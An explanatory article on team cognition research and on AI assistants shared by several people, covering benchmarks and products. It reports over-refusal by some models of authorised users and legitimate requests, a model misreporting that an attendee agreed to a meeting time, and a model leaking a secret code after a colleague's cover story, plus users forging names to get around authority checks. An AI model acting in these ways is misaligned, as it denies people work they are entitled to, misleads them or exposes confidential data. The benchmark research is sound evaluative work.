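# AI that models teams: how machines track and influence groups of people working together

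## What does a team have that its members, taken one by one, do not?

AI that models teams is software that keeps track of a group of people working together. It estimates who holds which role, what each person knows, where their understanding of the job differs and how they adjust to one another without talking about it. Some of these systems only monitor the group. Others advise it, run its discussions or do part of the work, which can change how the group behaves and what it decides. Developers train and test most AI assistants with one person giving instructions. Such an assistant could have detailed information about each of five colleagues but very little about them as a team.

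The idea that a team has something beyond its members' individual skills comes from psychology, where researchers have tried since the 1980s to identify and measure it. Psychologists use the word "team" for a group whose members hold different roles, depend on one another and work toward a common goal. They would call a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a nurse in one operation a team, but not ten examiners each marking a separate pile of scripts. Researchers who build AI for teams have taken most of their concepts from this work and face some of the same unsolved problems.

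### Three drivers and two routes

Suppose three colleagues drive to the same site every morning by route A or route B, and each takes route A on half the days. If their choices are perfectly correlated, all three take the same route as each other every day. If they choose independently, the chance that all three take A is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8, and the chance that all three take B is also 1/8, so they all match on 25% of days. They could also arrange for two to take one route and the third to take the other each day, rotating the odd one out and the routes evenly, so that the three never all match.

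Each driver's record is the same in every case, half A and half B. A model fitted to one driver at a time therefore predicts each driver equally well in every case, and it cannot distinguish a team that always travels together from one that never does. The difference can matter a great deal, because three rescuers lifting a beam must end up in the same place, while three searching a building do better to spread out.

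How often the drivers match is a team-level property, meaning a fact about how members' knowledge or actions fit together that can't be determined from separate descriptions of each member. Similarly, a group of people has a spread of heights, though no single person has one. To see how often the drivers match, an observer has to compare their three records day by day. That comparison still doesn't show why they match. They may have agreed on a plan, each may have learned to predict the others, or the police may close route B on Tuesdays. A good part of team psychology is an attempt to tell such causes apart.

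### Shared mental models

A mental model is a person's working picture of a system, used to explain what the system is doing and predict what it will do next. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas applied the idea to teams in 1990. They wanted to explain why expert teams often coordinate with hardly any talk, as *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) recounts. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse then developed the proposal in a 1993 chapter that researchers still cite as the source of the theory.

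A shared mental model is the overlap between teammates' understandings of the task, the plan and one another. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* lists the equipment, the task, the team members and the ways they have to interact as subjects the model can cover. Later researchers mostly group these into two kinds of knowledge. Task knowledge covers what has to happen and in what order, such as what a crew does when an engine fails. Knowledge of teammates covers their roles, strengths and habits, such as a particular co-pilot's tendency to go quiet when overloaded.

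Teammates can share an understanding of their task without sharing one of their team, or the reverse, and researchers can measure each separately. Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a combat flight simulator. Each student separately filled in grids comparing pairs of concepts, one set about the task and one about the team, and an algorithm scored how similar the partners' answers were. Pairs with more similar answers on either set tended to work together better and get better results afterwards.

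Team members' knowledge does not have to overlap completely, and in a team of specialists it could not. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, describe a scientific team in which one researcher sets the hypothesis, another oversees data-gathering, an AI agent writes the analysis code and a statistician reviews the result. They argue that members of such a team may know different things and even disagree, provided they understand those differences well enough to coordinate. They also warn that access to the same information does not give people the same basis for action, which matters for any AI that reads a team's files. For example, a plan in a shared folder can stay unchanged for a month while its implications for the work change.

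Similarity also differs from accuracy. Similarity is how closely teammates' models match each other, and accuracy is how closely they match a correct model, usually an expert's. Three drivers who all believe that the bridge on route A is open have similar models. If the bridge closed last night, they will coordinate well but all arrive at a closed bridge. An AI that rewarded agreement alone would still score them highly. In the studies that DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled, similarity and accuracy predicted performance about equally well, with correlations of .30 and .34, a difference too small to be meaningful.

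### Who knows what

Shared models describe what members know in common. The psychologist Daniel Wegner had already described nearly the opposite in 1985, when he proposed, first about couples, that people who spend a lot of time together come to use one another as external memory. He called this transactive memory, meaning a group's division of knowledge together with members' awareness of who knows what. Members learn each other's areas, pass new information to whoever covers the relevant area, and ask that person when they need it later. Hollingshead found that when the reward depended on the number of different words a pair memorised, couples memorised more between them than pairs of strangers did, probably because each partner skipped words in the other's subjects.

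What a team knows is also a property of the team as a whole. If two people each know 50 of the 100 facts a job requires, together they may know anywhere from 50 to 100, depending on the overlap. Whether they can use what they know depends on whether each has an accurate idea of who knows or has done what. Two engineers may each wrongly believe that the other checked the fuel, and testing each engineer's knowledge of fuel would not reveal the mistake.

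Both kinds of knowledge support tacit coordination, in which teammates anticipate and adjust to each other without discussion. For example, a nurse may hand over the right instrument before the surgeon asks. An outside observer can't tell from silence alone whether a team is working very well or its members have stopped paying attention to each other.

Understanding such a team requires theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend from what they do and say. The classic test is whether an observer can keep track of another person's false belief. Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021) built a team version of this test in the video game Minecraft for *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*. Three players search a collapsed office building for victims and leave numbered marker blocks near the doors for one another. Two players receive a key in which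 marker 1 means an empty room and marker 2 means a room with an ordinary victim. The third player's key swaps these meanings, and nobody tells the players that their keys might differ.

The error lies in the mismatch between the players' beliefs, each of which makes sense alone, and it could send a medic past a room with someone in it. The AI observer that Soares and colleagues designed therefore estimates each player's original key and, as a separate variable, the key that the team as a whole has adopted. Separating the two makes sense because a player who notices what the others mean by marker 1 may start using it their way, and the original key then no longer predicts what that player does.

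### The rival view: cognition in the exchange

Nancy Cooke, a psychologist at Arizona State University, argues in *Team Cognition as Interaction* (2015) that team cognition resides in the interactions between team members. The accounts described so far place it in the members' heads and compare what each member knows. In Cooke's theory, interactive team cognition, it is an activity that a team carries out in a particular setting, and researchers have to measure it at the level of the team. When a flight crew deals with an alarm, for example, the thinking consists of the call-outs, cross-checks and corrections, which researchers would miss if they only added up what each pilot knows.

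Teams of strangers tend to do worse than teams with long experience together, whatever they know about the task, which supports the view that a team's ability lies in its interaction rather than in its members' knowledge. *The Secret of Building Successful Teams*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of Cooke's article, attributes the gap to experienced teams knowing how to give information to the right member, and ask for it, at the right time. This is decent evidence that task knowledge alone doesn't explain team performance. It is weaker evidence against explanations based on members' knowledge in general, because knowing whom to ask is also knowledge, which Wegner called a directory. An experiment by Moreland and Myaskovsky in 2000 is also evidence against the interaction view. They gave group members written feedback ranking each other's skills before the group had worked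 together, and this alone improved both transactive memory and performance.

In the flight-simulator study, Mathieu and colleagues found that the way the pairs worked together fully mediated the benefit of having similar models, meaning that similarity had no further effect once they accounted for the interaction. Someone who sides with Cooke can read this as evidence that interaction produces the benefit, while someone who prefers shared models can reply that the models shaped the interaction. Both may be right, since people who interact repeatedly build up common expectations, which then guide how they interact. Recent reviewers tend not to choose between these accounts. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (2026), for instance, presents shared, interactive and distributed accounts side by side.

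The choice between these accounts matters in practice to someone designing an AI, because each calls for different data. Imagine an operation in which the nurse knows that the patient is allergic to a certain antibiotic and the surgeon does not. A system built around shared mental models would compare what the two know about the patient and find that only the nurse knows about the allergy. One built around transactive memory would check whether the surgeon knows that the nurse has the patient's history. A system built on Cooke's theory would detect that nobody read out the allergies before the first incision, as the nurse on this team normally does, without modeling anyone's beliefs.

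An advantage of that last system is that speech, messages and movements can be recorded without interrupting anyone, whereas beliefs have to come from questionnaires or inference. But it still has the silence problem, because when the usual exchange does not happen, the record of interaction cannot show whether the team has forgotten it or no longer needs it.

### How researchers measure it

Psychologists who study shared mental models have three common ways of finding out what a team member thinks. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) explains them using a flight-simulation game.

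With similarity ratings, each member gets a grid of task concepts, such as altitude, fuel and radar, and rates how closely each pair is related. Software such as Pathfinder turns the ratings into a network of linked concepts and scores how far two members' networks overlap. In the simplest version of this score, if two networks have six links each and four are the same, there are eight distinct links in total and the members share half of them. With a concept map, members arrange actions in a meaningful layout, often the order in which the team should carry them out. With a rating scale, members mark how far they agree with statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researcher computes how much the answers vary within the team.

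Only the first two methods capture how a person organises knowledge. A rating scale records how strongly someone agrees with a statement. For example, one study cited in DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's larger review asked people to rate the statement "We understand each other", and two teammates can both agree strongly with that while holding opposite plans.

The choice of method affects the answer. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 23 studies of shared mental models and compared how well each kind of measure predicted team process (how members plan, coordinate and back each other up) and team performance. The figures are correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, corrected upward to allow for noise in the measures.

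| Method | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings | .27 (6 studies) | .23 (9 studies) |
| Concept maps and card sorting | .17 (3 studies) | .31 (6 studies) |
| Rating scales | −.05 (5 studies) | .39 (6 studies) |

The bottom row is odd because rating scales have the strongest link with performance but essentially none with the teamwork that is supposed to produce it. The −.05 is an average over studies whose results varied widely, with a plausible range from −.52 to .43. Members of successful teams may feel, and report, that they understand each other whether or not their mental pictures match. This is a guess, since there are so few studies per cell, but it is a reason to be cautious about any AI that gauges a team's common ground by asking people whether they have it.

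Researchers measure interaction by looking at who speaks to whom, who volunteers information and who has to ask for it, how long requests go unanswered, and how these patterns change when something goes wrong. These measures fit Cooke's theory better, but most published studies still survey individuals and aggregate their answers.

An old objection is that a team has no brain, so "the team thinks the bridge is open" could be a figure of speech for what three people separately think, and a figure of speech cannot cause anything. Klimoski and Mohammed took up this question in a 1994 article, "Team mental model: construct or metaphor?" (a construct is something that researchers can define and measure). Mohammed and two co-authors answered it in 2010 with "Metaphor no more", a review of 15 years of research.

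The reply is fairly strong, since the measurement DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus describe doesn't require a group mind. The team-level quantity is usually the degree of similarity among individual models, a statistic like the spread of heights, and it predicts how teams perform. But the reply doesn't quite rule out the possibility that the name covers several different things. In their larger review, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus list some 50 terms in use for team cognition, and *Team cognition in healthcare simulation* (2025) defines it as an umbrella term for ten separate processes and representations. If three measures of "the" shared mental model relate to teamwork at .27, .17 and −.05, they are probably not measuring one thing. An AI that reports a single score for how aligned a team is has the same problem.

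### How much it matters

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many separate studies, have estimated how strongly team cognition of all kinds correlates with performance. The first large one, by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus in 2010, covered 65 studies and 3,738 groups. It found that team cognition had a correlation of .38 with performance and .43 with team process. The correlation with performance was higher when someone rated the performance (.44) than when researchers used an objective score, such as targets destroyed (.31). This difference would be expected if raters are partly swayed by how well coordinated a team seems.

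Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, repeated the analysis with nearly twice as many studies and found correlations of .35 with performance and .38 with process. A correlation of .35 means that team cognition accounts for about 12% of the differences in performance between teams. That is respectable for a psychological variable, but some of it overlaps with other causes, since teams that think alike also tend to be cohesive and to cooperate well. When Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues put cohesion and process into a statistical model first, those two explained 12% of the variance, and adding team cognition brought the total to 17%. So cognition seems to contribute something beyond visible teamwork, which counts against the full mediation in the flight-simulator pairs.

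The update reversed one result. In 2010 transactive memory predicted performance better than shared mental models did (.44 against .32). DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had a theoretical reason to expect this, since complementary knowledge is more of a team-level property than identical knowledge. In 2017 shared mental models were the better predictor of performance (.39 against .29), although transactive memory still predicted process better. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that today's more specialised and dispersed teams depend more on a shared understanding. They also acknowledge that researchers tend to measure the two concepts differently, so any comparison between them partly reflects the measures used. Because the ranking reversed when the number of studies doubled, a designer would do better to track both than to rely on either one alone.

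These numbers also don't establish that improving a team's cognition would improve its results by the same amount. Most come from correlations, and success may bring people's views together. In the 2010 data, the link between transactive memory and process was .78 in non-experimental studies and a smaller but still large .49 in experiments, where researchers can better isolate causes.

Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, asked which teams depend most on team cognition. The overall correlation is again .35, but this is hardly independent confirmation of the 2017 performance analysis, since the two papers share authors and the 107 studies appear to be nearly the same data. The new finding is that the correlation ranges from .22 to .42 by type of team. It was highest in teams whose members differ in social categories such as gender or culture (.42) and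 in teams that rely heavily on outsiders (.41). It was also higher in teams without a clear chain of command than in teams with one, and higher in teams spread across places or working hours than in teams that share a room. Niler and colleagues had expected newly formed teams to depend on team cognition more than established ones, but the data did not support this.

Their explanation is that a captain who settles disagreements, or a shared room where everyone can see a mistake as it happens, partly substitutes for a common understanding. If that is right, an AI that tracks how a team's knowledge fits together would most help a mixed, dispersed group with no obvious boss, and would be of rather little help to a crew that sits at one table under a captain.

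## Whose instructions should an assistant follow when a whole team shares it?

A team with no obvious boss may benefit most from an AI that tracks how its members' knowledge fits together, but it is also awkward for an AI to serve. Suppose a designer and a budget manager share one assistant. The designer tells it to order a prototype this week, and the manager tells it to hold all orders until next month. Both are principals, people on whose behalf an AI acts and whose instructions it gives weight to. The assistant can't obey both, and since neither is the other's boss, it can't use rank to choose between them. It also has to decide how much of what the manager has told it about the budget it may share with the designer.

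People who assist several colleagues learn on the job whose instructions to follow. Language models, the text-generating programs behind current AI assistants, have mostly been trained to please one person at a time.

### How the single user gets into a model

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the single-user assumption to the format of the training data and to the two kinds of training that usually follow.

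A chat template is a fixed pattern that turns a conversation into the text a model reads. It labels each message with a role, usually "system" for standing instructions from whoever runs the service, "user" for the person asking and "assistant" for the model's replies. Some templates add a role for developers, but the standard ones have no second user. When three colleagues write to one assistant, the software therefore has to put all their messages under the single "user" label, with each writer's name in front. A native multi-user template would give each person a separate role.

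Names in serialised messages are ordinary text. The designer could type the manager's name and a colon before a request, and unless the software caught this, the model would have to judge from the wording who wrote it. With a native template, the software that checked the logins would assign the roles, so the forged name would still appear under the designer's label. Nobody yet knows how much this would help in practice. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of marking who wrote what (the word "says", a bare colon, and tags like those in web pages) and found that models protected confidential information about equally well with each. But they could not test a native template, because none of the interfaces they used offered separate roles for several end users.

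Developers next fine-tune the model on example conversations, each paired with a good reply, which makes the model more likely to give that reply to that conversation. If every conversation contains only one person's request, the model gets no practice in granting one colleague's request while turning down another's, or in telling one person more than another about the same file.

In preference training, which comes next, raters compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to give each reply a single score, called a reward. If one reply scores d higher than another, the predicted probability that a rater will choose it is 1/(1 + e^−d). Suppose 70% of raters prefer a short reply to a long one. The best-fitting value of d is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of the short reply, and further training pushes the assistant toward short replies for everyone. The score describes the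 raters fairly well as a group, but it doesn't record who disagreed, and the other 30% might all be engineers who need the detail.

This mathematics can accommodate a team. The conversation x could include who is asking and what their job is, and a developer could collect separate ratings from people in different roles. The limitation comes from the data that developers have usually collected. Yang and colleagues infer this from published datasets and methods, since companies reveal little about how they train their latest models. At least one company has partly moved beyond this limitation. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the company taught ChatGPT "new social behaviors" for conversations among several people, such as deciding when to stay quiet.

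### Weighing several people at once

Yang and colleagues write the shared assistant's problem as a formula. Each user i has a utility U_i(a), a number for how good an action a would be for that person, and a weight w_i for how much that person counts. The assistant should pick the permitted action with the largest weighted sum:

maximise w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a)

Two kinds of rule determine what the assistant is "permitted" to do. Under a precedence rule, it may not follow a request at the expense of a conflicting request with higher authority. Under an access rule, it may not reveal private information to anyone the policy doesn't authorise to see it.

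The weights given to each person's preferences can alone determine which option the assistant chooses. For example, the assistant might be able to hold all orders (option X), worth 10 to the manager and nothing to the designer, or order a cheaper prototype (option Y), worth 6 to the manager and 5 to the designer.

| Option | Manager | Designer | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with equal weights |
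|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: hold all orders | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Y: order a cheaper prototype | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

Y wins if the two people count equally, and X wins once the manager's weight passes 5/9, or about 0.56. Both people's preferences and the options stay the same, so whoever sets the weights in effect makes the decision. Yang and colleagues assume that the weights come from outside, for example from company policy.

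The assistant applies the rules before it adds up people's weighted preferences. If ordering the cheaper prototype (Y) would reveal a confidential budget figure to the designer, an access rule excludes Y, and the assistant chooses X whatever the weights. A strict precedence rule is harsher than a large weight because how much people care makes no difference, so the manager's passing preference would override something the designer badly needs.

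Adding up utilities only makes sense if a 5 means the same for both people. The assistant also has to learn the numbers from the people themselves, who can gain by exaggerating. If the designer claims that Y is worth 10 instead of 5, Y's total at the unequal weights rises to 7.2 and it beats X.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues studied this difficulty in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), which Yang and colleagues draw on. An assistance game is a mathematical model of a helpful machine in which only the person knows what they want, so the machine has to infer it from their actions while trying to satisfy them. A single person benefits when the machine infers correctly, but when several people share the machine, each may gain by misleading it.

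Impossibility theorems about voting apply to such games. According to one of them, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every voting rule that involves no chance and can select any of three or more outcomes either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. So a cleverer formula for combining people's stated preferences would not, in general, remove the incentive to misreport them.

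Fickinger and colleagues looked for a way to discourage people from misleading a machine about their preferences. In their main example, people first choose among options while the machine watches, and the machine then chooses for everyone, maximising the sum of the payoffs it has inferred. People get what they choose in the first stage, so to mislead the machine they must pick options they like less. A colleague who wanted to look desperate for the quiet office would have to turn down other rooms on days when those suited her better. This sacrifice weakens the incentive to mislead without always removing it. Most requests to a workplace assistant require no such sacrifice, since anyone can type "urgent", so an assistant has reason to give more weight to what people do than to how strongly they word a request.

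### Testing models on conflicting colleagues

For their Muses-Bench tests, Yang and colleagues fixed the rules in advance and measured whether models could follow them. They did not address how to choose the weights. They ran 26 models through three kinds of workplace scenario with simulated colleagues. The table gives some of their results as percentages, with the average taken over the five measures.

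| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised users | Scheduling meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 | 82.6 |
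| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |

GLM-5.3, whose developer, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, lets anyone download it, had the best average of all 26.

In one case, a chief executive orders a halt to work on a new model, while an engineer asks the same assistant to carry on and post updates to a personal blog. Every user has an authority level, from 1 for an intern up to 9 or 10 for top executives, and the assistant has to follow the user with higher authority when requests conflict. An F1 score measures how well the assistant chooses which requests to accept. It drops when the assistant accepts requests it should refuse or refuses ones it should accept. If four requests are valid and the assistant accepts five, of which three are valid, its F1 is 2 × 3/(5 + 4), or 67%. A separate score measures whether the reply meets checkable requirements, such as a limit of 100 words.

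Nearly all the models met fewer of those details when users' requests conflicted than when they were compatible. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 94.2% to 86.8%, while GLM-5.3 lost only three points. A control experiment on four of the models gives only partial support to the natural explanation that they struggle to sort out who outranks whom. Yang and colleagues took the conflict cases, removed everyone except the users with the highest authority, and gave the model each remaining user's request on its own. Qwen3-30B improved by 11.0 points and GPT-4o-mini by 5.8. GPT-5.2 barely changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 7.1 points worse, so the presence of other users can't fully explain these two models' difficulty. Perhaps the requests in the conflict cases are harder even on their own.

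They also tested whether models follow the authority stated in the prompt or the authority that job titles suggest. They gave the highest authority level to the person with the most junior title and explained that authority came from owning the task. Three of the four models did as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, which suggests that it partly defers to seniority. That would be a mistake in a team where a junior nurse runs the checklist.

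In the access scenarios, the assistant guards confidential information, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Colleagues not on the list ask anyway, sometimes inventing an approval or pleading urgency. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused one of them at first, but after hearing a cover story it handed over a secret session code while still insisting that access to the vault was prohibited.

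Privacy protection tended to weaken as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% by the tenth, though Gemini 3 Pro lost less than a point and GPT-5.2 leaked nothing. But GPT-5.2 achieved this partly by refusing people who were on the list, and delivered the information to only 61.2% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same results. A manager who can't get the salary total from the assistant will probably bypass it. GLM-5.3 scored 98.1% for privacy and 92.9% for service, which suggests that a model can do fairly well at both when the policy is explicit.

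Yang and colleagues reran the same episodes on four models with only one person speaking and found no simple pattern. GPT-5.2 served 99.5% of authorised users when each was alone with it but 60.3% when others were present, apparently because unauthorised colleagues' attempts made it refuse legitimate ones too. However, it leaked information in 32% of episodes when alone with an unauthorised person and in none when others were present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite effect on privacy, where its score fell by 20.2 points over a conversation with others present and by 6.6 points without them. Testing either model on one user at a time would have given the wrong idea of how it behaves in a group.

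In the meeting-scheduling scenario, the assistant has to find a time that suits every required person. This was the hardest scenario for most of the models, and even GLM-5.3 failed a fifth of the time. In half the cases, people state their availability at the start, and GLM-5.3 succeeded in 85.2% of these. In the other half, some of that information comes out only if the assistant asks, and GLM-5.3 succeeded in 75.0%. In one failure by an older model, Llama-3-70B, an attendee said he was free on Wednesday only at 11:00 or 14:00 because of system maintenance. The model announced that everyone had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30 and told him that this time worked for him too.

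Yang and colleagues tested four models with the same people and calendars but had a single organiser speak for everyone. Success rose by 15 to 32 points for every model. The calculation needed to find a free slot had not changed, so most of the difficulty seems to come from following several people at once, each with their own constraints and replies. Success also fell as groups grew from two people toward twenty. But part of the gain may have come from the organiser, who reads from calendars, being more predictable than several simulated colleagues. When GPT-4o-mini played the colleagues instead of the stronger DeepSeek-V3, the same assistants' success dropped by 3 to 28 points.

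That sensitivity is the main reason to treat the absolute scores with caution. Human raters gave 60 of the access and meeting cases an average plausibility score of 4.18 out of 5, but no real team used any of these assistants. OpenAI has also released newer models since GPT-5.6 Sol, so current systems may score higher.

The tests are also limited because they treat authority as a number that nobody disputes. In the prototype example, the designer has a claim to decide what to build and the manager has a claim to decide what to spend, but one ranking from 1 to 10 can't express that. Yang and colleagues describe the fixed hierarchy as a setting of the test and do not recommend it for real use. They warn that an assistant which simply favours seniority could strengthen existing inequalities of power, and argue that users should be able to contest its decisions. They leave the general case of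 the formula, in which weights vary with the task, for future work.

### When the other person is not on the team

In Muses-Bench, everyone in the conversation is a principal, even the engineer whom the assistant has to refuse. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests a related case, where an agent acts for one principal while talking to a counterparty, someone whose interests may conflict with the principal's. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that face a similar situation when they phone businesses to dispute customers' bills.

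Li and Shi give the example of a used-car sale. The seller asks $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and she doesn't want the buyer to know this. The agent can fail her by stating the minimum, by giving in to "take it or leave it", or by remarking that she seems keen, which reveals no number but still weakens her position. It can also fail her by being too guarded, such as by refusing to summarise her own notes. Li and Shi count all of these as harm, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything.

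PrincipalBench has 75 items, and 13 models were compared on a core set of 36, each under three prompts. Nine models caused harm in fewer than 20% of cases, three did so in 53.6% to 75.3%, and one fell in between. The three high harm rates came almost entirely from over-refusal. Those models failed to carry out a legitimate request in 67% of cases and leaked information in 3%, whereas the better group failed in these two ways about equally often (14% and 12%). The groups differed even without any instructions about loyalty. Models from the same company could fall into different groups, as Qwen3-32B was in the better one and Qwen3.5-27B in the worse one.

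Li and Shi tried a prompt with seven rules about loyalty and a method for training small models to imitate a well-prompted large one. With both, fewer leaks came with more refusals, and no version they tested did very well at avoiding both problems. They argue that this tradeoff is a structural limit. GLM-5.3's results on Muses-Bench are some evidence against a general limit, but the tasks differ. Checking a list of who may open a file is much easier than judging whether a friendly remark reveals that the seller is in a hurry.

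A shared assistant will face both situations, sometimes with the same people. The manager and the designer are joint principals while they plan the prototype. If the designer then asks the assistant for help negotiating a raise with that manager, the manager becomes the counterparty, and the assistant should no longer tell either of them what it has learned from the other.

### What the developers' written rules say

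Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, including whose instructions come first. Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers teams in more detail. The January 2026 version names Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build services on Claude) and users as principals, and it allows for several users in one conversation. If the operator explains how to prioritise those users, Claude should generally follow that. One user may then have authority over a project's design and another over its resources, as in a complex human organisation.

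That is close to the case of the designer and the manager, and it shows why dividing authority by subject is both appealing and difficult. Ordering a prototype is a design decision, but it also costs money, so it could fall to either of them. If the operator hasn't said who decides, Anthropic sets no fixed ranking among users, and Claude has to judge from how organisations normally work.

The core of OpenAI's Model Spec is the chain of command, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents as the way to settle conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Each instruction has an authority level that depends mainly on its source. This works well for a dispute between a company and its customer, but two colleagues who type into the same chat are both users, at the same level. Under the *Model Spec* (2025), a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level if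 they conflict. That is sensible when one person has changed their mind, but applied literally to two people who disagree, it would favour whoever wrote last.

A developer could get around this by stating in its instructions that the manager decides on spending, and the chain of command would then make that ranking binding. OpenAI updated the Spec on August 18, 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern matters such as teenagers and false premises and don't mention multiple users. So both companies mostly leave it to whoever sets up the assistant to rank teammates.

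### What shared assistants do in practice

On November 13, 2025, OpenAI began piloting group chats with ChatGPT in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A week later, it announced that it would extend them to all logged-in users on its free and individual paid plans. Up to 20 people could join a chat. ChatGPT followed the conversation and decided when to respond, although anyone could call on it by name. To protect privacy, OpenAI kept each person's ChatGPT memory out of the chat and saved no new memories from it. ChatGPT therefore started each chat without knowledge of the members and could not carry what it learned about the group into another chat.

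One rule in the chats depended on who was in the group. If anyone under 18 took part, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for everyone. In the formula's terms, the most restricted member limited what the assistant could do for the whole group.

The experiment was short. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody could create or join a group chat from July 9, 2026, and existing ones would soon become read-only. OpenAI said it wanted to simplify the product. It gives no usage figures and reports no problem with how ChatGPT handled groups, so the closure is weak evidence about whether the idea works.

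OpenAI took a different approach in its next attempt, ChatGPT Space, a shared workspace where people and AI can edit documents together. The company announced it at its developer conference in September 2026. Each collaborator works with their own ChatGPT there, according to Keverenge (2026) in *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*. Members can also leave comments that assign work to ChatGPT or to one of OpenAI's Dots, agents that keep running in the background. OpenAI first offered Space to Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, then extended it to the cheaper Plus plan in November, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *OpenAI brings its collaborative Space hubs to Plus users*.

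Giving each person their own assistant avoids much of the problem of whom to obey, because each assistant serves only one person. But when people disagree, their assistants can make conflicting edits to a shared document. The designer's ChatGPT can write "order this week" into the plan, and the manager's can change it to "hold until next month". The two people still have to notice the change and settle the disagreement.

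Anthropic made the opposite choice with Claude Tag, released for the workplace chat service Slack on June 23, 2026 and still labelled a public beta. *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes one Claude in each channel that deals with everyone there. Members tag it to give it tasks, and it remembers relevant information from the channel. If administrators turn on "ambient" behaviour, it also takes the initiative, for instance by following up on unresolved discussions that have gone quiet. Anthropic says that its internal version creates 65% of its product team's code.

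In *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), Anthropic asks whose permissions should apply when several people are directing Claude. In its view, no single person would always be the right choice, so Claude acts under its own accounts, and administrators decide what those accounts can reach in each channel. A member without access to a code repository can therefore ask Claude to read it if the channel has permission, which Anthropic concedes is unusual. Administrators can prevent this by limiting a channel to what its least-privileged member may see, and Anthropic plans to add an optional check on the permissions of the person asking.

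This settles what Claude may touch, but not which of two colleagues it should obey. Anthropic's *How it works* explains that anyone in the channel can redirect a running task by replying in its thread, or stop it with a button, and Claude then posts who stopped it. Anthropic doesn't rank members for cases where their instructions conflict. If Claude posts a message in another channel, a line underneath says it did so on behalf of whoever last addressed it in the thread, even if that person only made one small correction to a task someone else designed.

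Memory is similarly open. Each channel has its own notes, and Claude can also save general notes from public channels and read them across the whole workspace. Anyone in a channel can correct or remove its notes, so the designer could delete a note that prototype orders need the manager's approval. An administrator who wanted that rule to last could instead put it in the channel's standing instructions, which would be the kind of operator guidance the constitution provides for. A log also records what Claude did and who requested each task, so a team could at least reconstruct a quarrel afterwards.

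Microsoft's Facilitator, an agent for meetings in Teams, largely avoids taking sides because its job is to run the meeting. The features Microsoft lists include tracking the agenda and the time, taking notes, and summarising decisions and open questions. It can also create and assign tasks when someone asks. An update added note-taking from phones and in meeting rooms (Microsoft, 2026). Only organisers and presenters can turn it on or off during a meeting, so this control depends on a person's role in the meeting, not their rank in the company.

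The makers of these products claim to track a good deal about a team's work, but very little about the team as psychologists understand it. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude reviews a channel's open threads and lists who is holding up each unfinished item. Facilitator alerts absent colleagues in the chat when people at the meeting mention them several times, which is a crude sign that the group needs something they know. Both features could help a team keep track of who knows what. But the companies do not claim that their products estimate whether members share a mental model, who is overloaded, or whether a silence means agreement. Any of these tools might record that the prototype order is on hold and needs the manager's approval. Even a complete record could leave a misunderstanding in place if the designer thinks the prototype is for testing and the manager thinks it is for a trade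 fair.

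## How can a machine infer whether teammates see the task the same way?

The designer and the manager may never mention what the prototype is for, because each thinks it is obvious. To catch the misunderstanding, an AI would have to infer what each of them probably believes from what they do and write. Many research systems that attempt this use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

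### From an action to a belief

The developer of such a system first lists the beliefs each member might hold. Here there are two, that the prototype is for testing and that it is for a trade fair. Each belief gets a prior, its probability before any evidence. When a member acts, the system multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is how probable that action would be if the member held that belief. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Each result is a posterior, the revised probability of that belief, and serves as the prior for the member's next action. The system does this for every member and then compares their beliefs.

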